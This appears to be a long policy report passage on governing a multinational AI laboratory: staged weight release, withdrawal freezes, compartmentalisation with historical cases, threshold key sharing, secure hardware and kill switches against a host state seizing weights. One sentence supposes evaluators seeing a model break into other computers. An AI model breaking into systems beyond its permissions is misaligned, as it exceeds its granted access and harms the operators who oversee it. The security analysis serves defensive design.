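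A successor rule would also stop transfers if the laboratory paused its research for safety reasons. This would suit a regime whose competitors had also paused, because the existing model would still be at the frontier. But if outsiders continued their research, public models would overtake the existing model while the members waited. The treaty could therefore release the weights as soon as a successor exists or a public model matches them.

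The delay could also depend on how long a state has been a member. For example, a new member might get only hosted access for the first two years, year-old weights for the next three, and four-month-old weights after that. This would stop a state from joining just before a big release, collecting the weights and leaving. If returning states had to start again as new members, a state that left would also lose its seniority.

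Such a scheme would be hard to negotiate, because a government that pays its full share from the first day will want the benefits immediately. It would also give the most to long-standing members, which already have the most trained people and know the most about the laboratory's methods. A long-standing member that left would therefore take home more than any newcomer could.

### Collecting before exit

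Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a departing state keeps receiving whatever weights and methods come due until its notice period ends.

The draft superintelligence treaty on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, partly to give inspectors time to check that the departing state can't develop dangerous AI. Finke recommends four months' notice for an agreement between the NATO states and China that would limit training compute. He wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of a state outside the agreement that has obtained enough chips to compete and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest such construction so far took about four months. A four-month notice period is fairly short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements.

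Neither proposal includes a joint laboratory that shares its results, so neither covers a state that spends its notice period collecting them. At the current rate of AI progress, the results collected in that time would add considerably to what the state keeps after leaving.

| What the laboratory would add during the notice period, at frontier pace | 4 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in its best index score | About 5 points | 14 points |
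| New top-scoring models | About 2 | About 7 |
| Saving in compute from better methods, at 3 times a year | 1.4-fold | 3-fold |

If the founding treaty had no withdrawal article, as in MacAskill's draft, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would supply the rules. A state could then leave only if every party consented, if the parties had intended to allow withdrawal, or if the treaty's nature implied a right to withdraw. A state relying on intention or implied right would have to give at least 12 months' notice, so omitting a withdrawal article could by default give a departing state a long time to collect assets before it left.

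The obvious remedy is to freeze transfers on the day a state gives notice. If weights are shared after a delay of *d* months and there is no freeze, the state's newest model at exit could be only *d* months old. With a freeze and a notice period of *n* months, it would be at least *d* + *n* months old. For example, if the laboratory shared its weights immediately and the notice period was four months, the departing state's newest model would be at least four months old at exit. A four-month delay without a freeze would ensure the same minimum age, but the remaining members would get their weights four months later.

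However, a freeze only works against a state that gives notice, and a state can leave without giving any. It can also wait for a major release, copy the weights and announce its withdrawal the next day. A freeze and a short delay in transfers therefore work best together. The delay protects the other members against a sudden exit, and the freeze stops a departing state from collecting more assets during its notice period.

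Freezing all of a state's benefits on the day it gives notice would go too far, because smaller members could no longer use the threat of leaving as leverage. Finke argues that states are more likely to break an agreement if it leaves them too little sovereignty. Under a full freeze, a government that wanted to leave might stay in the regime on paper and copy what it could. The members could reduce that temptation by withholding only new weights and unpublished methods. The departing state would keep its hosted access until the exit date, pay lower dues, and receive everything it had missed if it changed its mind.

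The freeze should begin when the notice arrives, whether or not the other members accept the withdrawal as valid. States can disagree about that for decades. Finke notes that the United Nations still does not recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

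## Compartmentalisation and its cost to research

Delays and freezes control what a joint laboratory sends out, but visiting scientists still learn a great deal by working there. Compartmentalisation limits what they learn by dividing a project so that each participant sees only the part needed for their work. A scientist who goes home can then take only her part with her. The drawback is that she and her colleagues can't freely share information that might help their research.

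### Dividing an AI project

Several teams work on a frontier model. One prepares the data, another runs pre-training (the long initial training on text), and a third handles reinforcement learning. Evaluators test what the model can do and how it misbehaves. Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside it, and a serving team runs it for users.

Most researchers never need a copy of the weights. They can send a job to the cluster and get back graphs and test scores, while a small operations team controls the storage. This is fairly easy to arrange, because the weights are a file and the laboratory can decide where to keep it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) recommends keeping weights on servers and off laptops from the second of its five security levels upward. But restricting access to the weights does not stop researchers from knowing the methods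 they used.

It is harder to divide knowledge of methods, and how well a division works depends on how much the teams need to tell each other. Roughly, the six kinds of work compare like this:

| Work | What the team needs from others | Can it work apart? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Results of training on different mixtures | Yes for collecting and cleaning, no for choosing the mixture |
| Pre-training | The data mixture, the model's design, records from the cluster | Hardly |
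| Reinforcement learning | A trained model and a supply of tasks | Yes for writing tasks, no for running the training |
| Evaluation | Permission to question the model, ideally without its filters | Mostly |
| Interpretability | The weights and the calculations made with them | Only on a smaller model or a secured machine |
| Serving | The finished model and its design | Yes for operators, less so for engineers who speed it up |

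Evaluation is the easiest part of the research to separate. Testers can work in another building, using the model through hosted access, and they are probably more honest if they had no part in training it. They still need some facts from other teams. For example, an evaluator who doesn't know whether the test questions were in the training data can't tell whether the model solved them or had memorised the answers.

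Google's 2022 report on its PaLM model shows why data and pre-training are much harder to separate. The model's error jumped about 20 times during training. Each time, engineers went back to a copy saved shortly before the jump and skipped a few hundred batches of data, and the problem went away. To check whether the data was bad, they fed the same batches to a copy of the model from another stage of training, and the error didn't jump. A jump required both a particular batch and a particular state of the weights. A data team working alone would have found nothing wrong with its data, and engineers who couldn't choose the batches couldn't have run the test.

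### Need to know at five levels

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research institute RAND, sets out what it would take to protect AI methods from increasingly capable attackers. It has five security levels for methods, separate from the five for weights, so a laboratory could guard its weights closely and its methods less so. Compartments begin at level 2.

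| Level | Attackers it should stop | How the laboratory divides knowledge | Some of the demands on staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it | Security training, formal exit procedures |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Compartments with codewords, access lists and logged transfers | Screening, spot checks, monitoring for unusual behaviour |
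| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | Travel rules, reporting of relationships, compulsory holidays and job rotation |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers | National clearance, no remote work on secret methods, possibly living on site |

In an example that illustrates the levels, a researcher on a data team wants to know how the efficiency of a secret training recipe depends on the data mix. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. At level 3, someone cleared for the recipe writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings, and sends it through a monitored channel. Level 4 adds approval by two people and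 a hidden mark that identifies the recipient's copy.

At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. An administrative office passes on her request, two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a removable drive.

Research usually involves many such questions. Suppose a project needs 30 answers, and each takes ten minutes by chat or two working days through the office. The total wait grows from five hours to 60 working days. She could do other work in the meantime, but she would probably ask fewer questions, and nobody would know what she had missed by not asking.

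The levels rest on the judgement of 20 experts, not on measurements of how much research slowed. The experts agreed that protecting methods requires compartments. They disagreed about whether the strictest rules were worth the drawbacks, though those who wanted strong security mostly accepted that the drawbacks were serious.

Some of the level 5 rules would be very difficult for a joint laboratory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues limit access to people cleared by a single country, such as the United States, and rule out routine sharing with foreign governments or foreign staff. A laboratory that followed these rules would no longer be joint. Its members could instead vet their own nationals to a common standard, but each would then depend on the others' vetting, as the Americans did when they accepted Britain's assurances about Klaus Fuchs.

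Belfield also thinks developers may need help from intelligence and security agencies to reach the two highest security levels for model weights. When he wrote in 2024, no company had reached even level 3. An American company would know which government to ask, but a joint laboratory would have to choose whose agencies could inspect its networks and staff, and those agencies would learn a great deal about its work.

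### Open and closed programmes

Petropoulos and colleagues would sort whole research programmes into two security tiers instead of dividing the steps in building one model. Lower-tier programmes would mostly run through networks of universities and companies across the member states. Upper-tier programmes would work on dual-use subjects such as cybersecurity, and would almost always use in-house teams with very little outside collaboration.

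This is probably the most workable of the divisions so far. Each team keeps the people it needs, and member states without access to the upper tier still get research money and jobs. The weak point is the choice of tier, which the institution's leaders would make after a three-month trial, before the programme runs for another five to seven years. An interpretability programme might begin as open science, and its researchers might then find a way to make training much cheaper. The leaders could move the programme to the upper tier, but its partners would already know the result.

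Petropoulos and colleagues also want "systems engineers" to keep the programmes from becoming isolated. They would follow work across the institution, connect researchers who could help each other and look for practical uses. DARPA, the American defence research agency, spent 7–9% of its research budget on such people in 2017. Systems engineers would reduce the harm that the divisions do to research, but they would also know more about the whole institution than almost anyone else. A state would therefore gain far more if one of them returned than if a specialist did. The laboratory might do better to give these jobs to permanent staff than to people on loan from governments.

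### When a state puts the pieces together

RAND's compartments limit what any one employee can reveal, but a departing state may get back dozens of employees, who can combine what they know.

Suppose a laboratory has *k* compartments of equal size and a state has *n* scientists there, each placed at random. The probability that the state has at least one person in every compartment is

*P* = Σ (−1)^*j* × C(*k*, *j*) × (1 − *j*/*k*)^*n*, summed from *j* = 0 to *k*,

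where C(*k*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* compartments out of *k*. With six compartments, ten scientists give the state a 27% chance of covering them all. Twenty give it 85%, and thirty give it 97%.

One scientist in each compartment may not know enough to rebuild the work, but by this calculation random placement gives little protection against a state that sends many scientists. The laboratory would instead have to keep each state's nationals out of at least one important compartment. Members would have to agree on which compartment to close to each state, and some would resent the decision.

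If the laboratory trained an AI assistant on records from every compartment, anyone who could question it might also learn what the compartments were meant to hide. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for controls on using secret methods as training data from level 2 onwards, and at level 4 they rule out coding assistants hosted outside the laboratory. The laboratory would need to host its own assistants, with separate ones for each compartment, and none of them could find connections between the results of teams in different compartments.

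### Los Alamos and the colloquium

The best-known dispute over compartments took place at Los Alamos in 1943. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, wanted each person to know only what the job required. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between the project's sites without his permission, and the message to most workers was "Stick to your knitting!" Production workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge didn't know what the uranium was for.

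Some physicists thought this kind of secrecy had already delayed the bomb. In 1940, one group at Columbia University studied fission and another studied how to separate uranium isotopes. Leo Szilard, a member of the fission group, later complained that restrictions had reduced contact between the two. As a result, he said, neither realised that separated uranium would make a small bomb possible, although his group had made the necessary measurements. British physicists who could discuss both subjects did realise it, and their government told the Americans in 1941.

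Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, accepted tight controls on contact with the outside but wanted his scientists to talk freely among themselves. In March 1943 he invited the physicist Enrico Fermi to a three-week conference there. He wrote in the letter, published as *Oppenheimer’s Invitation to Fermi* (1943), that information had been "so highly compartmentalized" that the participants would gain a lot from a long discussion.

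Oppenheimer's deputy, Edward Condon, who had directed research at the electrical company Westinghouse, resigned on 26 April after only a few weeks. Seidel's *Here's your damned organization chart* recounts that Condon believed the security rules would cut the laboratory off from the other sites whose work it depended on. He told Oppenheimer that the policy meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". Oppenheimer never found a proper replacement.

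Condon was right about the problem. That May, a committee reviewing the laboratory noted that its scientists had heard of uranium hydride, a possible bomb material, more or less by accident. They could exchange certain chemical and nuclear data with the Chicago laboratory through named representatives, but couldn't discuss how its reactors worked. That summer, estimates of when uranium and plutonium would arrive were so vague and contradictory that the laboratory's board said it couldn't draw up a schedule. Groves's office didn't agree to let Oppenheimer visit Oak Ridge until November.

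Inside the laboratory, Oppenheimer mostly got his way. Under rules he had settled by June, staff could read a document if it would help them work better or keep secrets more easily, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. The theorist Hans Bethe suggested a weekly colloquium where scientists could hear about the whole project. Groves objected that anyone who attended regularly would learn too much. Oppenheimer replied that the colloquium was good for morale and that people would keep secrets better if they understood why doing so mattered.

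They compromised. Scientific staff could attend, but technicians couldn't, and Groves banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from the other sites. A physicist who attended could still get a fairly complete picture of how to build the bomb.

Richard Feynman, then a young theorist there, told two stories that support Oppenheimer. In one, the army had assigned technically trained recruits to run calculating machines without telling them what the calculations were for. They solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the purpose, they solved nine in three months, nine times the earlier rate. Practice may explain some of the gain, and Feynman may have exaggerated, but he said the recruits began to invent better methods and work at night without supervision.

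Workers at Oak Ridge were storing uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain the danger, which meant telling people there what the army had kept from them. An AI laboratory could make a similar mistake if engineers gave a model access to other computers without knowing that evaluators had seen it break into some.

The barriers between the sites slowed the laboratory's work, but it still successfully tested a bomb in July 1945, less than 27 months after Condon left.

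### What Fuchs knew

At least three people at Los Alamos spied for the Soviet Union during the war. Fuchs, the most important, belonged to the scientific staff and could attend the colloquium. Groves could reasonably have said that this justified his worries. The Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spies* notes that the Soviets learned what hadn't worked as well as what had, and the colloquium was a good place to hear about failures. Theodore Hall, another physicist, gave the Soviets a separate account of the bomb's design, so they could check the two spies' information against each other.

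But need-to-know rules would not have kept the main secret, the design of the implosion bomb, from Fuchs, even if Groves had closed the colloquium. Los Alamos National Laboratory says that Fuchs knew as much as anyone about the bomb because he had a major part in developing it. David Greenglass, the third spy, was an army machinist whom the rules kept out of the colloquium, but he passed on sketches of parts from his own workshop.

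So the case mostly shows a failure of vetting. Stricter compartments might have kept Fuchs and Hall from learning about subjects outside their own work, but they would not have protected the laboratory from a trusted person at the centre of the project. An AI laboratory would have the same problem with whoever ran its largest training runs.

The barriers between sites kept some knowledge from a friendly state. The British mission learned bomb design at Los Alamos but not how Hanford made plutonium. This division was workable because scientists at Los Alamos could do most of their work without knowing how Hanford operated. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably the division between chip design, cluster operation and model training. A state whose scientists had worked only on training methods might leave without knowing how to run a very large cluster.

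### Sealed centrifuges

The uranium company Urenco goes further and lets customers run centrifuges without seeing inside them. Urenco grew out of a 1970 agreement between Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to develop gas centrifuges together. When the company built a plant in New Mexico, the United States received the enriched uranium but not the design of the centrifuges. A specialist manufacturer supplied them as "black boxes", and only its cleared staff could work on the insides. The operator controls the uranium gas going in and coming out. France replaced its old enrichment plant with one that uses these centrifuges on the same terms, and Russia has supplied centrifuges to China in a similar way.

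These are good examples of secrecy making cooperation possible. The three founding states would hardly have exported centrifuges if every buyer had learned to make them. Because the design was sealed, they could sell to countries they trusted as customers but didn't want as competitors. An AI regime could likewise admit a less trusted state early and give it useful services, but exclude it from research on the methods. If the laboratory had to share everything with every member, its founders would probably admit fewer states.

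This arrangement suits centrifuges because they need little attention. A good one spins for many years without maintenance, and if it fails, the operator can shut it off and leave it in place. The operator doesn't need to improve it. A health ministry that uses an AI model to summarise patient records is in much the same position, but a research group that wants to know why the model makes a particular mistake is not.

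A state that seized the plant and cut open a sealed centrifuge would still have to learn to manufacture thin, precisely balanced rotors before it could copy the design. But anyone who extracted the weights from a sealed computer could use them at once, so an AI black box depends on encryption and secure hardware.

The black box also doesn't hide the technology from the people who design and make the machines. In 1972, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. He soon visited the enrichment plant at Almelo, although his clearance didn't properly cover what he saw there. In the autumn of 1974, he spent 16 days at Almelo helping to translate secret German documents about an advanced centrifuge into Dutch. When a colleague noticed him taking notes in a foreign script, Khan said he was writing a letter home.

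Khan left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 and didn't come back to his job. He took centrifuge designs and a list of the companies that supplied the parts, which may have been as useful as the designs. Pakistan was enriching small amounts of uranium by 1978, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Khan got the documents because a joint German-Dutch project needed a translator. Integrating work across countries creates jobs like this, in which someone fairly junior sees material from several places. At a joint AI laboratory, the equivalent might be the person who merges code from different teams or maintains the shared record of experiments. Such people need stricter vetting than their job titles suggest.

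### Measured costs of restricted knowledge

Nobody has run a controlled comparison of an open and a compartmentalised large AI laboratory. Three economics studies come reasonably close by measuring the effects of restricting knowledge or lifting a restriction.

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret. They could not publish the inventions or apply for patents abroad. The government lifted most of the orders in 1945. Daniel Gross compared the technical fields in which a company had received orders with other fields. He found that companies moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and that the shift lasted until at least 1960. Other inventors built less on the secret inventions, and fewer of those inventions reached the market. But the orders seem to have kept the technology out of public view.

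The purpose of those orders was close to that of an AI regime, so the lasting shift away from secret fields is a warning that researchers who can't publish may choose other subjects or another employer. The evidence is incomplete, though, because a company might have kept inventing in a secret field but stopped applying for patents.

Heidi Williams's 2013 study of the human genome gives a clearer estimate. A public project and the company Celera were both sequencing human genes. The public project released its data freely, while Celera let academics look at its data but restricted how they could share it, and required companies to negotiate a licence for commercial use. The restrictions on a gene ended when the public project sequenced it too, which happened by 2003 at the latest. Williams compared about 1,700 genes that only Celera had sequenced in 2001 with genes already in the public data,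 and followed the Celera genes before and after the restrictions ended. She estimated that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20–30%.

The restrictions lasted about two years at most, but the difference between the two groups of genes persisted for years after they ended. This suggests that a laboratory that publishes its methods after a delay may not undo the harm of withholding them. But scientists who avoided Celera's genes could study others, so the loss to science as a whole may have been less than 20–30%. In a later study, Williams and Bhaven Sampat found that gene patents had no important effect on follow-on research. Patenting an invention requires publishing it, so the restrictive terms on Celera's data may have done more damage than ownership did.

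Fiona Murray, Philippe Aghion and colleagues studied how research changed after a restriction on access was eased. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering laboratory mice, and demanded terms that many universities disliked. In 1998 and 1999, it agreed with the US National Institutes of Health to give academic researchers much easier access. Murray and colleagues compared citations to papers that had introduced mice made with these methods, before and after the agreements, with citations to papers on other engineered mice. Follow-on research increased significantly, and much of the increase came from work in new directions.

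This resembles a laboratory's decision about whether outside universities can use its models. The loss from refusing them access is easy to underestimate, because the people already working on a subject carry on and nobody sees the projects that newcomers would have started. The comparison fits a divided laboratory less well, because scientists there still have a powerful model, good colleagues and a shared employer, and can ask for information through official channels.

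All three studies measure the effect of withholding knowledge from outsiders, whereas compartments withhold it from colleagues. The effect on colleagues could be smaller, since a manager can move someone to a team that needs her, or larger, because colleagues depend on each other's results every day.

Even a moderate slowdown could matter in a race. If compartments slowed a laboratory's research by a quarter, a figure taken from the middle of Williams's range, it would make nine months' progress in a year while public developers made twelve. If its best model began four months ahead of the best open-weight models, that lead would shrink by three months a year and disappear after 16 months.

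## Weight custody by encryption, shared keys and secure hardware

Compartments can keep most scientists away from the weights file, but the state where the laboratory stores the file could still seize it. Weight custody means the arrangements for who can store, decrypt, run or copy model weights. To guard against an American seizure, MacAskill's draft for Forethought proposes kill switches and encrypted weights that at least six of the nine founders would have to agree to unlock.

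### Splitting a key among nine states

Encryption turns the weights into a file that nobody can read without the key, a short secret number. The simplest version of MacAskill's scheme would keep copies of the encrypted file in several countries and split only the key. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests in a footnote a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, a form of threshold secret sharing in which a set number of holders can rebuild a secret but any smaller group learns nothing about it.

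*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only if at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they need 462 locks, and each scientist carries 252 keys. Nine founders who wanted the same rule of six would need 126 locks and 56 keys each. Shamir's method gives each holder a single number instead of a set of keys.

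Suppose three states want any two of them to be able to recover the secret number 5. They choose a random slope, say 3, and draw the line *q*(*x*) = 5 + 3*x*, which equals the secret at *x* = 0. The first state gets *q*(1) = 8, the second gets *q*(2) = 11 and the third gets *q*(3) = 14. Two points determine a line, so any two states can recover the 5. One state alone cannot determine the secret, because a line through its point can take any value at *x* = 0.

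Real schemes keep only the remainder after dividing by a prime number, which makes every possible secret equally likely. If the prime is 17, a state that knows only its own share, 8, can find exactly one line for each secret from 0 to 16 and has no reason to prefer any of them. For a threshold of six, the founders would replace the line with a curve that has five random coefficients, so that six points are enough to determine the curve but five reveal nothing about the secret.

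### One founder leaves with its share

A founder that leaves can't decrypt anything with one share, but it would need only five accomplices. The remaining eight can replace their shares without changing the key, using a technique from *Proactive secret sharing* by Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues. In the small example, they would pick a second random line that equals zero at *x* = 0, such as 4*x*, and add its values to the old shares. The shares 8, 11 and 14 become 12, 19 and 26, which leave remainders of 12, 2 and 9 when divided by 17. Any two of these new shares still give the secret, 5. But someone who combines the first state's old share, 8, with the second state's new share, 2, gets 14 instead of 5.

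The old shares still work with each other. Nine existed when the founder left, and any six can rebuild the key. At least four of the remaining eight founders must therefore destroy their old shares, so that at most five exist, including the leaver's. Shamir pointed out that a leaving holder deletes a share only by making it inaccessible even to himself, and a founder that has stayed could secretly keep its old share just as easily. A share of a typical key is 32 bytes long and fits on a slip of paper. In *Proactive Secret Sharing without Erasures*, Cojocaru, Kiayias and colleagues (2026) note that no scheme on ordinary computers can renew shares securely unless the holders erase the old ones. They designed a scheme that doesn't require erasure, but it needs quantum computers.

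This is probably a small risk in practice. To decrypt the weights, the leaver would need help from five remaining founders that had kept their old shares and were willing to betray the other three. Those five could decrypt the weights without the leaver if one more remaining founder joined them. The laboratory would also use a new key for each later model, and the leaver would hold no share of those keys.

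Several founders leaving at once would be more serious. *Pivot* (2026) describes a protocol that can move a shared key to a new group, with a new threshold, without anyone rebuilding the key. Each old holder splits its share among the new holders and proves that it hasn't altered the share. But the transfer works only if enough old holders take part to meet the old threshold.

| Founders that leave together | Founders that remain | Remaining founders that must destroy old shares | Refusals that block decryption if the threshold stays at six |
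|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | At least 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | At least 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | At least 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | They can't issue new shares | They can't decrypt at all |

If four founders left together, the other five could no longer decrypt their own stored models. A sealed backup of the key would prevent that, but whoever held the backup could decrypt the weights without anyone else's help.

### The model must be decrypted to run

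Encryption protects a stored weight file, but chips normally need the decrypted weights to run the model. Computing with encrypted weights is possible but far too slow for a frontier model. The practical alternative is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that the computer's operator isn't supposed to be able to read or change.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains how this works on machines with Intel processors and Nvidia AI chips. The processor encrypts the memory of a sealed virtual machine with keys that the operator never has. The hardware then measures the software it has loaded and signs a report, a step called attestation. A remote party can check the signature against the manufacturers' keys and use the report to confirm which program is running before sending it a secret.

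The founders could add their key shares to this sequence. Each founder would check the report and send its share only if the machine was running a program that the founder had approved. Once six shares had arrived, the sealed area would rebuild the key without revealing the whole key to any founder, then decrypt the weights and start the model.

Attestation shows only which program is running. An approved program with a hidden function that sent out the weights would pass the check, so the founders would have to inspect the code and the build process. An Anthropic white paper on secure services of this kind lists the environment where engineers build the software among the parts that need protection.

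*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes two ways to tie weights more closely to particular chips. One uses tiny manufacturing differences as a fingerprint, so that the model works properly only on the matching chip. The other, from the company Taalas, builds the weights into the silicon. Its chips produce about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, roughly ten times as many as an ordinary AI chip. A joint laboratory could give member states such chips for routine work. A state that left would keep a working model, but it couldn't install a newer one on those chips and would find the old one hard to retrain or copy. A well-equipped laboratory might still be able to read the weights from the silicon.

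### Limits on outgoing data

The laboratory can also make it slow to copy weights out of a data centre. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft set of requirements for resisting the most capable states, requires every machine that handles weights to be inside a "weight enclave". Each enclave occupies one building, runs only authorised software and limits how much data can leave over the network. Staff must carry anything larger out on encrypted drives, under guard.

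The cap on outgoing data can't be very low if the model serves many people. A model that writes 10,000 tokens a day for each of a million users sends out about 40 gigabytes of text daily. A thief who could use the whole cap would need 26 days to send out the 1,050 gigabytes of Mistral Large 4, or six days for the smallest compressed version. That still gives guards far more time than the 14 minutes it would take over an unrestricted link.

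The standard forbids network connections between enclaves and leaves open how developers could train one model across several sites. This is a problem for MacAskill's plan to spread the computing over several countries, because the laboratory would have to train each model in one place or get an exception for traffic between sites. If it runs finished models at every site, each host country has a copy of the weights within reach. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping weights in a few places and warns that protection against the most capable states could take many years to develop.

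None of these limits would stop a host government that sent people in to remove the machines.

### Hardware in its owner's hands

Chip companies designed trusted execution environments mainly for cloud customers worried about other tenants, hackers and curious administrators. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the designers accepted weaker resistance to physical attack to keep the systems fast, so customers still have to trust the cloud company to guard the building.

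In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that an attacker with physical access to a machine could extract secrets from the latest Intel and AMD secure hardware. SecurityWeek reported that the attack, called TEE.fail, also defeated attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, which relies on the processor beside them. A remote founder could therefore not be sure that its key share was going to a sealed machine. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirmed that its product is not meant to stop such physical attacks, and AMD took the same position.

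The chips may also leave the weights unencrypted in their own memory, but published accounts conflict about Nvidia's Blackwell generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Blackwell chips encrypt this memory, which the previous generation did not. The paper did not test this, because no cloud company yet offered Blackwell chips with that encryption enabled. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that both generations leave the weights unencrypted in memory and restrict which programs can read it, because encryption would slow every calculation. An AI regime would need to establish which account is correct before it relied on the chips.

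University researchers carried out the 2025 attack, so a government that has its own laboratories and possesses the machines could presumably do at least as well. Better hardware may come, but a tamper-proof module for weights still needs to be designed and built. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks the field's most important tasks, with help from more than 20 experts and officials, and places confidential computing fourth and such a module eighth.

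Some proposed chips would have a sealed enclosure and an extra processor that enforces agreed rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes enclosures that show signs of tampering from ones that permanently disable the chip when someone tampers with it. Signs of tampering are enough for inspectors who want to catch a cheat, but almost no use against a state that has openly seized a data centre. Weight custody therefore needs the self-disabling kind, although a false alarm would destroy a chip worth perhaps $30,000.

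### If the host state seizes the data centre

When a state without a data centre leaves, the others can close its accounts and renew their key shares. A state that hosts a data centre also has the machines. If it gives notice, the others can shut the machines down and remove the files during the notice period, so the danger is that it seizes them suddenly.

Suppose the United States takes over the laboratory's American data centres. If the machines are off, the split key protects the weights, because the United States gets only encrypted files and has one share of the key, which is useless without five more. If the machines are running, the key is already inside them, and American officials could start asking the model questions without extracting the weights.

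The founders could prevent this by making their consent expire. The approved program might require new approvals from six founders every week and erase the key if they didn't arrive. The United States would then have at most a week of ordinary use, unless its engineers could break the sealed hardware in that time or had already learned how, which they could do by practising on their own chips.

Kill switches address the same problem by shutting down the machines. A switch that needs a signal from abroad is weak, because the host controls the cables and can block the signal. A switch that stops the machines when a regular signal fails to arrive is harder to defeat, but a broken cable could also trigger it. The founders would also have to decide how many states must agree to use the switch. If any one of nine states could act alone, and each had a 1% chance a year of doing so by mistake or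 in a quarrel, the chance of a needless shutdown would be nearly 9% a year. If two had to agree, and their errors were independent, it would be about 0.3%.

Forethought accepts that the United States might refuse kill switches and proposes a milder variant, in which each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy its own chips if it thought others were breaking the agreement. This would restrain the United States only if the other founders owned some of the chips on American soil and could still destroy them after the United States seized them. Destroying chips in Germany or Japan would eliminate half the regime's computing power but leave the American half running.

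Kill switches also can't disable copied weights. Once American engineers had the weights, they could run them on other chips, and losing the laboratory's machines would at most slow further training. The kill switch therefore has to work before the host extracts the weights.

### Soviet warheads in Ukraine

States have faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads were in Ukraine, along with 176 intercontinental missiles and several dozen bombers. Under an agreement that month, Russia's president needed the consent of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to use them. This resembled a shared key only slightly, because Moscow held the launch codes and only a political promise required it to get Ukraine's consent.

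Ukraine still had possession of the weapons and took over administration of the bases, and in July 1993 its parliament claimed ownership of the weapons. Its factories had built some of the missiles and guidance systems, so it had engineers who could have worked on replacing the controls. A commonly cited estimate from the time is that Ukraine could have gained full operational control in 12 to 18 months. It would then have struggled to maintain the warheads, which Russia had designed and serviced.

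Nobody tested the estimate. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads in return for reactor fuel, compensation and security assurances, and the last ones left for Russia in 1996. Ukraine lacked the launch codes, which gave the other governments time to negotiate, but it could still bargain with the warheads it held. A state that seized an AI data centre might likewise offer to return it for better terms.

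A lock that held for a year would be more useful in AI, at least while strong public models exist, because anyone could probably download an equally good model before whoever seized the locked one could open it. If the regime had held back competing models, the seized model would still be valuable after a year.

Encrypted weights in storage are safer than the warheads were. The file is worthless without its key, while engineers who can't get a warhead's codes can still rebuild it using the uranium or plutonium inside. Weights on a running machine may be much less safe, and a state that extracts them can copy them as often as it likes.

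### American bombs on NATO bases

The United States is thought to keep about 100 nuclear bombs in Europe, at bases in countries such as Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. Some allied air forces train to drop them. American troops guard the bombs until the US president releases them, and coded locks prevent their use without authorisation.

The locks followed a warning from Congress. In late 1960, a congressional delegation toured European bases and found nuclear weapons on allied aircraft with very few American guards, in one case a lone sentry beside the plane. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons in NATO countries. Later versions shut out anyone who entered too many wrong codes.

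The failed coup in Turkey in July 2016 tested the arrangement a little. Turkish authorities cut the power to Incirlik air base, where outside experts thought about 50 American bombs were stored, and arrested the base's Turkish commander. Nobody tried to take the bombs. A few hundred American guards couldn't have held the base against the Turkish army for long, but attacking them would have meant attacking the United States. The locks would also have kept the bombs unusable for some time.

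An AI regime could copy this by stationing guards or technicians from other founders at each data centre to watch for tampering, report a seizure at once and perhaps erase the keys by hand. But in NATO a much stronger state controls the locks on weapons in weaker states, whereas under MacAskill's scheme New Zealand and the Netherlands would help control the locks on machines in the United States. Dutch technicians could report an American seizure, but their government could do little to punish it, except perhaps by cutting off exports of chipmaking equipment.

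### What shared custody costs

The loss of computing speed seems bearable. Asad and Grunseid compared the same eight-chip machine with and without confidential mode. Well-configured models lost 1–3% of their speed when answering questions and 10–13% in training. Software not adapted to confidential mode could lose 30–40%. If the training penalty held for a whole cluster, a $1.1 billion run would cost roughly $110–140 million more. Asad and Grunseid work for the company Confidential.ai. They did not test security, and they did not measure traffic between machines, which matters a great deal in a frontier training run.

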